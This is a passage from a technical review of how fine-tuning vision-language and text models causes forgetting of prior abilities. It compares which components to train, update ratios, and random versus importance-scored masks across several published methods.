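| Part trained | Gain on each skill right after its stage | Gain on all five skills at the end | Prior abilities at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | +9.2 | −27.4 |
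| Image encoder | +9.6 | −0.5 | −10.8 |
| Connector | +2.3 | +1.7 | −1.3 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | +13.0 | −23.3 |
| Attention, all four matrices | +24.9 | +23.1 | −0.6 |
| Attention, output matrix frozen | +14.9 | +14.5 | +0.2 |
| Feed-forward, all three matrices | +31.1 | +15.5 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward, down matrix frozen | +30.5 | +27.1 | −2.1 |

Training only the gate and up matrices taught the model nearly as much as training the whole language model and caused less than a tenth of the forgetting. It also left the model better at the five skills, because later stages did less damage to skills learned in earlier ones. Training attention as well brought no consistent further benefit.

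Forgetting depended strongly on the order in which the skills were taught, which the averages don't show. In the default order, which ends with clock reading, training the whole language model lowered scores on prior abilities by 9.5 points, so the other two orders must have averaged a loss of about 30. When Zhu and colleagues taught each skill separately to the original model, the average loss was 2.8 points. Teaching counting lowered prior scores by 7.7 points, while teaching bird identification did not lower them, even though it raised the bird score by 40 points.

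The default order was also tested on two other models. Each cell in the table gives the average of the gains measured right after each stage, followed by the change in prior abilities after the final stage. The first column repeats the averages over the three orders.

| Part trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
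| Attention | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |
| Feed-forward | +31.1 / −15.7 | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| Gate and up | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |

Attention was the safest part of the language model to train in all three, but on LLaVA-NeXT it still cost 7.7 points.

### How much of the decoder is attention?

In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the decoder's vectors have 3,584 entries, while its key and value vectors have only 512. The query and output matrices therefore hold 3,584 × 3,584 weights each, or 12.8 million, and the key and value matrices 1.8 million each. That makes about 29.4 million attention weights per layer. The three feed-forward matrices hold 67.9 million each, or 203.7 million per layer. Over 28 layers:

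attention share = 822 million / (822 million + 5,703 million) ≈ 12.6%

The share is about 10.8% when the input and output embeddings are also counted, so attention-only training updates a fairly small part of this model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has full-length keys and values, it would update a third of the layer weights.

The number of trainable weights is a poor guide to forgetting when the weights belong to different parts of the model. Training the gate and up matrices, which hold 3.8 billion weights (an update ratio of 0.58 with all the decoder's layer weights as candidates), lowered performance by only 2.1 points, while training the image encoder, which has about 400 million weights, lowered it by 10.8.

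### Forgetting as a shift in output

Zhu and colleagues argue that much of this forgetting is a shift in which words the model tends to output. Answers in the counting data always contain a number, so training can lower the loss partly by making numbers more likely everywhere. The LLaVA model that was trained on digits and labelled an aeroplane an 8 had a similar problem.

Their explanation draws on research on text models that treats feed-forward blocks as a kind of memory. Each pattern that the gate and up matrices detect adds its own column of the down matrix to the running vector, which makes some words more likely and others less. If training can change those columns, a pattern that occurs in nearly every input may start to make numbers more likely. If the down matrix is frozen, training can still change when each pattern is detected and how strongly, but not which column it adds. This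 limits the shift towards numbers but cannot rule it out, because a column that already makes numbers more likely could be used more often.

The order of discovery supports this account. After the surprising attention result, Zhu and colleagues formed their hypothesis and used it to predict that freezing the down matrix would reduce forgetting, which it did.

They also measured the shift directly by having the model caption the same 100 pictures at intervals while training on counting. At each position in a caption, they recorded the highest probability the model gave to any of 38 number tokens, such as "7" or "three". They averaged these values over positions and captions to get the number bias. For example, a four-token caption with values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.90 and 0.07 would have a number bias of 0.25.

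Training the whole language model or the full feed-forward blocks raised number bias sharply, while training attention left it near its starting level. Across methods and stages of training, number bias had a Spearman correlation of −0.84 with the prior-ability score. When asked to describe a picture of knitted boots, the model with trained feed-forward blocks got the object and colours right but also gave a count: "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange."

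A correlation like this could arise because both quantities change during training. An experiment with an older method, learning without forgetting, is better evidence of cause. This method penalizes the model when its output probabilities on new-task examples drift from those it gave before the current stage. With the penalty, feed-forward training in the default order ended with a prior-ability average of 75.9, compared with 72.8 without it, and a five-skill average of 71.0, compared with 72.0. So restraining the outputs protected prior abilities even though every feed-forward weight could change. However, the method required keeping a second copy of the model in memory, and training ran at a little over half the speed.

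### Skills that come back

Some lost abilities returned without any retraining on them, which is the most striking evidence for an output shift. These are the scores after each stage of the default order when Zhu and colleagues trained the whole language model.

| Benchmark | Before | Birds | Counting | Medical | Scene text | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 87.1 | 87.3 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 72.0 |
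| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 66.4 | 67.5 | 46.4 | 63.5 | 67.2 | 59.0 |
| SeedBench (mixed skills) | 72.4 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 65.3 |
| Average of all eight | 76.4 | 76.3 | 66.4 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 66.9 |

Training on counting lowered the average score by ten points, and training on medical questions then restored nearly eight. The medical data contained no ordinary documents, so much of the model's ability to read them must have survived the counting stage. The model's bias toward answering with numbers grew when scores fell and shrank when they recovered. The medical task, where many questions need a yes or no answer, showed the same effect before the model was trained on it. Its score dropped from 35.2 to 4.4 after the counting stage.

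Recovery was only partial. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the medical task introduced a milder bias, but they did not measure it. Training on clock reading also lowered the SeedBench score, which training on counting had barely changed. Clock reading comes last in the default order, so those results can't show whether the score would recover with further training. In the order that starts with clock reading, performance did recover afterwards.

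In an extreme case, training only LLaVA-NeXT's image encoder and connector lowered its average score on prior abilities from 59.8 to 8.2 after the bird stage and 2.3 after the counting stage, but the average recovered to 44.7 after the medical stage. The decoder was frozen throughout, so it cannot have lost any stored knowledge. The bird score also fell from 32.6 to 4.2 during bird training, so this looks more like failed training than ordinary forgetting.

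The account is less convincing about why training attention causes so little forgetting. Attention's output matrix writes to the running vector, as the down matrix does. Yet training it along with the other attention matrices lowered performance by only 0.8 points, whereas adding the down matrix to the gate and up matrices lowered it by 13.6. Scale is one possible reason, since the down matrix has more than five times as many weights as attention's output matrix, and in the later layers the feed-forward blocks often changed the token scores more than twice as much as attention did.

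### How many layers to train

Hwang and colleagues trained the last 4 decoder layers, then the last 8, and continued adding layers towards the input. Forgetting was worst once training reached the early layers. Merging methods remained effective when the last 4 to 16 layers were trained, but their performance fell sharply beyond that. Experiments in earlier papers had mostly trained only later layers. Model Tailor's trained the last 12 layers of LLaVA, and SPIDER's trained fewer than 5 layers at the end of the model.

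The next table shows NVILA-Lite-2B after training on ImageNet-R, with the last 20 of its 28 layers trainable. The prior-ability figures average six benchmarks.

| Method | Prior abilities | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 62.3 | 22.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 21.7 | 92.3 |
| DARE | 21.5 | 92.4 |
| Grafting | 26.1 | 90.0 |
| Model Tailor | 33.4 | 80.3 |
| SPIDER | 45.1 | 91.9 |
| Model-Dowser | 58.8 | 90.3 |

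Extending training to all 28 layers lowered prior abilities further, to 13.8 with full fine-tuning and 56.6 with Model-Dowser.

Merging can also have the opposite problem, preserving prior abilities but learning the new task poorly. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, again with 20 trainable layers, grafting kept the score on prior abilities at 60.7, close to the original 61.0, but reached only 67.3 on ImageNet-R, compared with 89.7 for full fine-tuning.

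These experiments do not show that early layers are especially fragile. Hwang and colleagues always chose which layers to train by working back from the output, so every run that trained an early layer also trained all the later ones, and therefore more weights than runs limited to later layers.

Zhu and colleagues found that training only the first 23 of LLaVA-OneVision's 28 decoder layers taught the new skills about as well as training all of them and avoided much of the forgetting. When they trained only the last 5, the model forgot little but also learned little. In a separate analysis, they traced most of the change in token scores to the last four or five layers.

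That contradicts the idea that early layers are the main source of forgetting, but it is consistent with the measurements behind that idea. Training early layers changes the input to later layers, and if those are also trainable, they may turn the change into a strong output bias. If so, freezing the last few layers would limit forgetting even when most of the decoder is trainable. Testing this on NVILA would require a run that trains only its early layers.

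The findings on merging are harder to reconcile. Merging worked well for Zhu and colleagues even though their training had reached the first layer. They trained the feed-forward blocks in all 28 layers and used WiSE-FT, which moves every trained weight the same fraction of the way back to its original value. Keeping 30% of each change worked best of the five settings they tried. In the default order, merging raised the final score on prior abilities from 72.8 to 75.9 and lowered the average on the five skills from 72.0 to 70.3.

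The most likely explanation is that the weights moved less in this training, which made one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.000005, whereas Hwang and colleagues made five passes at 0.00002. Depth may make merging harder but not be enough on its own to make it fail.

### Feed-forward training with protection

Liao and colleagues also found feed-forward blocks risky to train in their component tests of AWARe. In the IconQA tests, training these blocks lowered the score for prior abilities from about 61 points before fine-tuning to below 30, even with AWARe freezing the most active neurons. Training attention and the connector gave the best balance.

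The loss is far larger than in LLaVA-OneVision, where training the feed-forward layers on a single skill lowered scores by an average of 1.4 points. AWARe's training conditions seem to have been much harsher, since full fine-tuning on IconQA reduced scores on all four of its prior-ability tests to almost zero. Both studies link forgetting to training the feed-forward layers, but they differ on how much forgetting it causes.

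Liao and colleagues interpret the collapse as a sign that feed-forward weights hold most of the model's general knowledge. Their test cannot distinguish lost knowledge from a biased output, because either would produce wrong answers. Briefly training the collapsed model on a different task and checking whether its scores recovered would help tell them apart.

The evidence on freezing the connector is mixed. Freezing it lowered AWARe's IconQA score by about 10 points, but in the LoRASculpt experiments it improved both the IconQA score and prior abilities. AWARe otherwise trains only part of the connector, while the LoRASculpt run trained all of it, so the effect of freezing may depend on how much the connector can change and which other components are trained.

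### Words missing from the new data

Research on text-only models points to a part of the model that the multimodal experiments on depth and components kept frozen. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained existing models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and code. They then repeated the training with different groups of weights frozen.

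In five settings, with models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest typical gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without slowing the learning of Korean. Freezing an equal number of weights outside the embeddings removed only 0.4% to 12%.

The affected weights belong mostly to tokens that are rare in the new data. At every position, training raises the score of the correct token and slightly lowers the others, so a token that is never correct only has its score lowered. The gradients that lower it are tiny but all point the same way, so Adam, which divides by the typical gradient size, turns them into almost full-sized steps.

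Han and colleagues fix this by raising epsilon, a small constant that Adam adds to the denominator of that division, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone. For a weight with a typical gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the step shrinks from about 83% of full size to 0.05%. The change removed 39% to 68% of forgetting in seven settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters.

This finding neither conflicts with the results from LLaVA-OneVision and NVILA nor explains their forgetting, because the output embeddings could not change in either model. LLaVA-OneVision still developed number bias, so freezing these embeddings is not enough to prevent an output shift. If a developer trained them on a task with short answers, most of the vocabulary would never be a correct token and the same drift could occur, but Han and colleagues did not test multimodal models.

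When the new data used familiar words, the results looked more like those from multimodal models. In two Pythia models fine-tuned on English instructions, freezing the output embeddings reduced forgetting by less than 3%, while freezing the feed-forward blocks reduced it by 28% and 40%.

Han and colleagues' results for attention are harder to interpret. On Korean instructions, freezing attention reduced forgetting by 43% and 30% in the same two models, with almost no loss of learning, so updates to attention were apparently contributing to forgetting. Training attention alone is a different test, because changes to attention may be harmful only in combination with changes elsewhere. They leave open whether changes to attention cause forgetting on their own.

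### Choosing individual attention heads

Updates can be restricted more finely, to individual attention heads. Each head in an attention block has its own slices of the query, key and value matrices and compares tokens separately. *From Parameters to Data* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced P2D, a method for text models that trains only a tenth of the heads. To choose them, it runs a 20-step trial on 100 examples and picks the heads whose weights changed most by its measure.

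Which heads are tuned matters for learning. With all the training data, tuning P2D's heads gave an average score of 56.2 across three tasks and three models, compared with 46.6 for random heads and 54.7 for full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tested forgetting separately by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B on general chat data and re-testing it on two question-answering benchmarks.

| Method | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
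|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74.23 | 88.14 |
| Full fine-tuning | 56.34 | 61.89 |
| LoRA | 63.12 | 71.56 |
| P2D | 67.45 | 78.23 |

P2D avoided about 62% of the loss from full fine-tuning on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but it still lost 6.8 points on MMLU and 9.9 on ARC-Challenge. In a decoder with LLaVA-OneVision's proportions, a tenth of the attention weights is only about 1% of the layer weights. LLaVA-OneVision lost just 0.6 points after five tasks with all its attention weights trainable.

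This conflicts with any general rule that attention is safe to train, although the models, data and benchmarks all differ. The forgetting test also did not include runs that trained random heads or all of attention, so it cannot show whether P2D's choice of heads reduced forgetting. In the earlier CLIP experiment, training weights chosen for their sensitivity to the new task caused more forgetting than training random ones. Training a random tenth of the heads might likewise have caused less forgetting than training P2D's selection, though the model might also have learned less.

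## Results across update ratios

The same percentage can mean opposite things in different papers, as with the 10% settings of Model Tailor and Curvature-Guided Mixing. The table therefore converts each method's usual setting to an update ratio. For methods that work after training, this ratio is the share of trained weights that keep their tuned values.

| Method | What the percentage counts | Usual setting | Update ratio | Candidates |
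|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-Dowser | Weights updated | 10% | 0.1 | All weights in the chosen decoder layers |
| AWARe | Rows frozen | 30% | 0.7 | Query, key, value and connector weights |
| Curvature-Guided Mixing | Weights returned to original values | 10% | 0.9 | Weights in the trained layers |
| Model Tailor | Weights removed by definition, but weights kept in the results | 10% | 0.1 | Weights in the trained layers |
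| SPIDER | No preset percentage | – | About 0.5 | Weights in the trained layers |

Model Tailor's results at different percentages are hard to interpret because the paper uses the percentage in two ways. Zhu and colleagues define it as the share of parameters to remove, but at 10% their LLaVA model keeps 273 million tuned weights out of 2.7 billion, which makes it the share kept. They report that raising the percentage helps prior abilities and hurts the new task, which fits the share removed. But they also find that performance improves steeply up to 10% and then levels off, and they conclude that most of the tuned changes are redundant. That conclusion makes sense only if the percentage is the share kept.

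### Scored and random masks from 10% to 90%

Hwang and colleagues ran the most informative sweep, fine-tuning all 28 decoder layers of NVILA-Lite-2B on ImageNet-R at five update ratios. At each ratio they compared Model-Dowser's mask with three random masks of the same size. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 62.3 on six tests of prior abilities and scored 22.2 on ImageNet-R.

| Update ratio | Prior abilities, random | Prior abilities, scored | ImageNet-R, random | ImageNet-R, scored | H-score, random | H-score, scored |
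|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.5 | 56.6 | 90.7 | 90.5 | 68.0 | 69.7 |
| 0.25 | 49.0 | 53.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| 0.5 | 39.2 | 47.5 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 55.0 | 62.7 |
| 0.75 | 25.6 | 35.5 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| 0.9 | 20.4 | 24.9 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 33.4 | 39.2 |
| 1.0 (full fine-tuning) | 13.8 | 13.8 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

At a ratio of 0.1, most of the improvement in prior ability came from limiting the number of trainable weights. Training a random tenth of the weights instead of all of them raised the prior-ability score from 13.8 to 54.5, and choosing that tenth by importance added only 2.1 points. A random tenth shares, on average, only 10% of its weights with the tenth chosen by importance, so two sets with little overlap gave similar results.

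The choice of weights mattered more at middle ratios, where the scored mask preserved 8 to 10 points more than the random ones. Its advantage shrank again at 0.9, partly because a random mask at that ratio includes about 90% of the weights in the scored mask.

In Hwang and colleagues' table, the gap between Model-Dowser and the random masks is largest at an update ratio of 0.75, though they describe it as largest at 0.5. The gap at 0.5 is more reliable, because the standard deviation of the random masks' H-scores was 0.8 there and 5.5 at 0.75. At 0.5, they report p-values of 0.003 for the plain average and 0.004 for the H-score. These match the results of a test in which Model-Dowser's score is taken as exact and only the spread among the three random masks is counted. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the H-score at 0.1, so the small advantage there could be due to chance.

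They repeated the sweep on LLaVA-1.5-7B and with COCO-Caption as the new task, again training every decoder layer. The next table shows by how many points the scored mask beat the random average on prior abilities.

| Update ratio | NVILA, ImageNet-R | NVILA, COCO-Caption | LLaVA, ImageNet-R | LLaVA, COCO-Caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
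| 0.5 | 8.3 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.75 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The advantage is largest at intermediate update ratios in all four columns. On LLaVA, it had nearly disappeared at a ratio of 0.75, where performance on prior abilities fell from 61.0 before training to below 14, even with the scored masks.

These runs show little trade-off between learning the new task and retaining old abilities. On ImageNet-R, the smallest ratio lowered accuracy by at most two points. On captions, it improved the new-task score as well. NVILA's caption score with random masks was 134.8 at a ratio of 0.1 and 105.2 at 0.5, compared with 98.2 for full fine-tuning. Five passes over 10,000 captions may be too much training for an unrestricted model. Since 0.1 was the smallest ratio tested and the best in every setting, the best ratio may be even lower.

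Some forgetting also doesn't show in the averages. After caption training that updated only a random tenth of its weights, NVILA's average on prior abilities was 62.3, the same as before. But its score on the Chinese version of MMBench rose by 10.7 points, while its scores on TextVQA and OKVQA fell by 3.3 and 4.1.

### Other experiments with random selection

Random masks can cover far less than a tenth of a model's parameters. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) found that text models trained with random masks learned new tasks about as well as those trained with other methods that update few parameters. Larger models could be trained with sparser masks.

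Sparser masks needed much higher learning rates. On SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the best learning rate for a mask covering 0.001% of the weights was as high as 0.1. At that rate, training with the other methods quickly diverged. Models trained with sparser masks also ended up further from their original weights.

This makes the sweep by Hwang and colleagues harder to interpret, because they used a learning rate of 0.00002 at every ratio. With a higher learning rate, their smallest masks might have learned more and forgotten more. Some of the protection against forgetting at a ratio of 0.1 may therefore come from a learning rate lower than is normal for a mask that small.

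Half fine-tuning, as Huang and colleagues describe it, picks a new random half of the parameter blocks to update at every step. A block has about a one-in-a-million chance of staying frozen for 20 steps in a row. By the end of a normal run, practically every block has changed, but each has received about half the usual number of updates. Half fine-tuning is therefore closer to a shorter run of full fine-tuning than to training with a fixed mask.

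Huang and colleagues compared SPIDER, half fine-tuning and full fine-tuning in six settings, training the connector and the last two decoder layers. Each cell gives the average score on prior abilities, followed by the score on the new task. Before training, the prior-ability averages were 61.4 for VILA1.5-3B and 61.1 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Model and new task | Full fine-tuning | Half fine-tuning | SPIDER |
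|---|---|---|---|
| VILA, Flickr30k | 47.0 / 66.7 | 51.7 / 70.2 | 55.4 / 83.5 |
| VILA, COCO-Caption | 48.2 / 102.1 | 50.2 / 106.2 | 55.9 / 122.7 |
| VILA, IconQA | 41.4 / 87.1 | 50.1 / 88.2 | 55.3 / 84.1 |
| VILA, ScienceQA | 52.2 / 75.8 | 56.2 / 76.8 | 59.3 / 76.0 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 51.8 / 61.6 | 54.0 / 62.9 | 57.6 / 79.8 |
| LLaVA, COCO-Caption | 48.8 / 92.0 | 46.2 / 79.9 | 54.5 / 114.7 |

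Half fine-tuning beat full fine-tuning on both measures in five of the six settings and did worse on both in the sixth. In the five where it helped, it prevented 15% to 43% of the forgetting. The fixed random masks with a ratio of 0.5 in Hwang and colleagues' sweeps prevented 21% to 65%. Keeping the same weights frozen throughout may therefore work better, but none of these studies ran both versions under the same conditions.

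SPIDER preserved more prior ability than half fine-tuning in every setting, although it scored lower on the new task when that task was IconQA or ScienceQA. Its graded mask may account for some of the difference, so the table does not isolate the benefit of choosing weights well.

### Is it enough to protect a few weights?

Hwang and colleagues conclude that importance is highly concentrated, so a model can tolerate large updates as long as its most critical weights stay fixed. Their results at a ratio of 0.9, where the mask freezes only the top-scoring tenth of weights, offer little support for this conclusion. On ImageNet-R, that mask raised the score for prior abilities from 13.8 to 24.9 on NVILA and from 9.4 to 10.2 on LLaVA.

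AWARe seems to need far less freezing. Liao and colleagues varied the share of frozen rows from 1% to 90% while training LLaVA-1.5-7B on IconQA. Before training, the model averaged 61.1 on prior abilities and scored 23.2 on IconQA. The third column below gives AWARe's ratio as an approximate share of all decoder-layer weights, excluding the connector.

| Rows frozen | Update ratio | Share of decoder-layer weights trained | Prior abilities | IconQA |
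|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 24.8% | 58.4 | 82.7 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 22.5% | 58.5 | 86.1 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 17.5% | 60.1 | 86.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 12.5% | 60.5 | 86.0 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 7.5% | 60.5 | 80.6 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 2.5% | 61.0 | 54.6 |

Comparing the results by the third column removes much of the apparent conflict. AWARe chooses from only a quarter of LLaVA's decoder-layer weights, so about three quarters of them stay fixed even at "1% frozen". Its whole sweep therefore falls in the range where Model-Dowser also caused relatively little forgetting, and it trains the components that earlier experiments found safest.

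Forgetting also depends on which weights are trained, not just how few. Choosing rows by AWARe's score preserved about 10 points more than choosing the same number at random, a larger benefit than Model-Dowser's score gave at any ratio up to 0.25. Liao and colleagues tested random rows only at 30%, so it's unclear whether their score's advantage also peaks at middle ratios.

Yang and colleagues report the strongest result for protecting a few weights. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, prior abilities stayed nearly constant as Curvature-Guided Mixing restored from 10% to 90% of the trained weights to their original values. Restoring more than the usual 10% mainly lowered the new-task score.

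They say that restoring 10% preserves almost all general knowledge. That fits the result for LLaVA trained on OKVQA, where the method recovered nearly all of a 15.7-point loss. After training on Flickr30k, however, it recovered somewhat less than 70% of the loss on both models, raising the score from 53.6 to 61.3 on LLaVA and from 68.1 to 73.3 on Qwen, whose original score was 75.7.

A small update ratio is fairly safe in all of these results, but they differ at a ratio of 0.9. Yang and colleagues trained only the later layers, and full fine-tuning did much less damage in their runs. Their score also uses the size of each weight's change, which is not available when a mask is chosen before training. When a weight is frozen from the start, training can also push other weights further to compensate, which may cause new damage. Applying Curvature-Guided Mixing to a model whose layers were all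 trained would help show which of these differences matters.

### What a very small budget costs

Training too few weights lowered accuracy in AWARe's sweep. With 90% of the rows frozen, IconQA accuracy was 54.6, compared with 86.9 at the usual setting.

The results depended heavily on how the trainable weights were spread across layers. Liao and colleagues also tried freezing the same share of rows in every layer instead of ranking all rows together. With 90% frozen, this version scored 84.1 on IconQA, almost 30 points more than the joint ranking, and 60.3 on prior abilities. A joint ranking can leave some layers with almost nothing to train, which may explain the difference.

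IconQA and COCO-Caption may also understate how much performance on the new task is lost by updating few parameters, because AWARe beat full fine-tuning on both. Liao and colleagues found a clearer loss on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On medical questions, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 35.7% to 52.1%, while AWARe raised it to 47.7%. On driving scenes, full fine-tuning raised it from 21.3% to 56.0%, while AWARe raised it to 46.3%. AWARe thus missed more than a quarter of full fine-tuning's gain on each task. However, after medical training with AWARe, the model averaged 70.7% on five tests of prior abilities, compared with 71.1% before training and 21.0% after full fine-tuning.

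A text-only experiment updated even fewer parameters and gave up more performance. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model with about 494 million parameters. Each memory layer is a table of 16,384 rows, from which the model retrieves a few for each token. At every training step, the method updates at most 512 rows per table, choosing rows that the current examples use heavily relative to ordinary text. That is about 3% of the rows, or 1.4 million parameters across three tables. The model's original weights stay frozen.

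They trained on 60,000 medical exam questions from MedMCQA. They measured forgetting with TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and with perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better).

| Method | MedMCQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.9 |

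Sparse memory avoided nearly all the forgetting but gained less than half as much as full fine-tuning, 2.5 points compared with 5.4. Learning depended on how the rows were chosen. The version in the table compares how often the new examples and ordinary text use each row. A rule that instead counted the batches of ordinary text that used each row gained only 0.2 points, with the same number of rows per step.

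Making the strength of each memory layer trainable raised the gain to 3.4 points but lowered the TriviaQA score to 22.3. This variant trained only three extra numbers, so even a tiny addition to the trainable parameters can matter if it affects every input.

The comparison with Model-Dowser is loose because sparse memory is not a mask on existing weights. The selection of rows changes at every step, and up to 44 million memory parameters can change over a run. Gupta and colleagues also trained the memory layers on 50,000 assistant replies before the medical questions, and they did not separate the effect of that stage from that of the sparse updates.

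### Head-to-head results

In their main comparison, Hwang and colleagues trained the last 20 decoder layers. Model-Dowser had the highest H-score on four new tasks with both NVILA and LLaVA, leading the next method by between 0.9 points (LLaVA on IconQA) and 10.7 points (NVILA on ImageNet-R). The table gives H-scores for the two tasks on which they also tested random masks. The random-mask column comes from their sweep, where they trained every decoder layer.

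| Method | NVILA, COCO-Caption | NVILA, ImageNet-R | LLaVA, COCO-Caption | LLaVA, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 39.7 | 35.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| DARE | 39.1 | 34.9 | 72.3 | 42.7 |
| Grafting | 49.2 | 40.4 | 69.2 | 63.8 |
| Model Tailor | 44.7 | 47.2 | 75.8 | 55.7 |
| SPIDER | 78.3 | 60.5 | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| Random tenth, all layers | 85.2 | 68.0 | 79.1 | 67.6 |
| Model-Dowser | 85.7 | 71.2 | 79.9 | 69.7 |

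Training a random tenth of the parameters ranks second in every column, even though training more layers generally causes more forgetting. Most of Model-Dowser's lead over the older methods therefore doesn't depend on scoring parameters by importance.

SPIDER also changed about five times as many of NVILA's weights as Model-Dowser did. At an update ratio of 0.5, closer to SPIDER's, Model-Dowser's H-scores on NVILA were 72.7 for captions and 62.7 for ImageNet-R, compared with SPIDER's 78.3 and 60.5. Model-Dowser was training eight more layers in those runs, so they do not show which method is better, but its large lead in the main comparison depends on its updating fewer weights.

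Liao and colleagues compared AWARe with a different set of methods on LLaVA and also found their own method best. After IconQA training, AWARe scored 60.1 on prior abilities and 86.9 on the new task. LoRASculpt came closest on their summary measure, with 56.1 and 85.3, followed by SPIDER with 55.0 and 85.3.

### Why the published rankings resist comparison

The studies differ in which parts of the model they trained and at what learning rates, so the harm from full fine-tuning, the usual baseline, ranges from mild to severe. The last column gives the share of the model's original score on prior abilities that remained after full fine-tuning.

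| Study and model | Decoder layers trained | Learning rate for the decoder | Passes over the data | Prior abilities remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, VILA1.5-3B | Last 2 | 0.0001 | 5 | 67–85% |
| Huang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Last 2 | 0.0002 | 5 | 80–85% |
| Yang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Last 12 | 0.0001 | 1 | 76–81% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Last 6 | 0.00001 | 3 | 86–90% |
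| Hwang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Last 20 or all 32 | 0.00002 | 5 | 7–94% |
| Liao and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | All 32 | 0.00002 | 3 | Below 1% |

Recovering five points is a large improvement in some of these rows and a negligible one in others, because the amount lost to full fine-tuning varies so much. Even with the same model and the same new task, IconQA, full fine-tuning preserved about 90% of prior abilities in Hwang and colleagues' 20-layer run and 0.2% in Liao and colleagues' run.

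The papers do not even agree on how well LLaVA-1.5-7B performed before fine-tuning.

| Study | Flickr30k | COCO-Caption | IconQA | OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 3.5 | – | – | 0.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 11.7 | – | – | 52.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | 25.3 | 110.5 | – | 58.0 |
| Hwang and colleagues | 25.3 | 40.3 | 0.1 | 58.0 |
| Liao and colleagues | – | 40.4 | 23.2 | 58.0 |

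Differences this large probably come from how the prompts are worded or how the answers are scored. A model that initially scores near zero because its answers are in the wrong format can gain dozens of points by learning the right one.

Results for rival methods are also inconsistent. Two teams tested DARE on LLaVA with Flickr30k as the new task, both keeping 10% of the parameter changes from fine-tuning. In Zhu and colleagues' test, DARE scored only 25.6 on captions, compared with 77.1 for full fine-tuning, but preserved nearly all prior ability. In Hwang and colleagues' test, it scored 66.3, compared with 67.3 for full fine-tuning, and led to about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning did.

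Some comparisons may also reuse published numbers. SPIDER's COCO-Caption results in Liao and colleagues' table match those in Huang and colleagues' paper to two decimal places, on the new task and on all four tests of prior abilities. They apparently come from Huang and colleagues' earlier run, which trained two decoder layers and started from a caption score of 110.5. Liao and colleagues' own model started from 40.4.

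All the multimodal models in these comparisons date from 2023 to early 2025 and have language decoders with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they are much older and smaller than the leading models of late 2026. If Xu and Zhang's finding about size carries over from text models, larger models may need an even smaller share of trainable weights, but none of these sweeps tests that.

### What the H-score hides

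An H-score can rise a lot while forgetting barely changes. When Hwang and colleagues trained the last 20 layers of LLaVA on COCO-Caption, Model-Dowser reached an H-score of 79.9, compared with 72.9 for full fine-tuning. The caption score rose from 100.0 to 123.6, but the prior-ability average rose only from 57.3 to 59.1. The caption gain alone would have raised the H-score to 78.3, while the prior-ability gain alone would have raised it to 74.3.

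Grafting preserved more prior ability than Model-Dowser in the same test, with an average of 60.1. But its caption score was only 81.6, so its H-score was 69.2, below that of full fine-tuning. Ranking the three methods by H-score therefore gives the wrong order for forgetting.

A plain average over tasks can mislead in the same way. Liao and colleagues trained LLaVA on five subjects in turn, and AWARe finished with the highest average, 62.1, ahead of 60.3 for DISCO, a method designed for such sequences. Yet AWARe lost more on the earlier subjects, an average of 6.7 points compared with 5.6 for DISCO. Its accuracy on medical questions fell from 59.4% just after that stage to 47.0% at the end. AWARe's final average was higher because it had initially learned each subject better, averaging 67.5 immediately after each stage, compared with 64.8 for DISCO.

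## Whether a mask does more than a lower learning rate

The case for choosing weights by importance score rests on three claims:

1. Forgetting happens because training changes weights that prior abilities need.
2. Importance scores can identify those weights.
3. For the same gain on the new task, freezing those weights preserves more than simpler ways of changing the model less.

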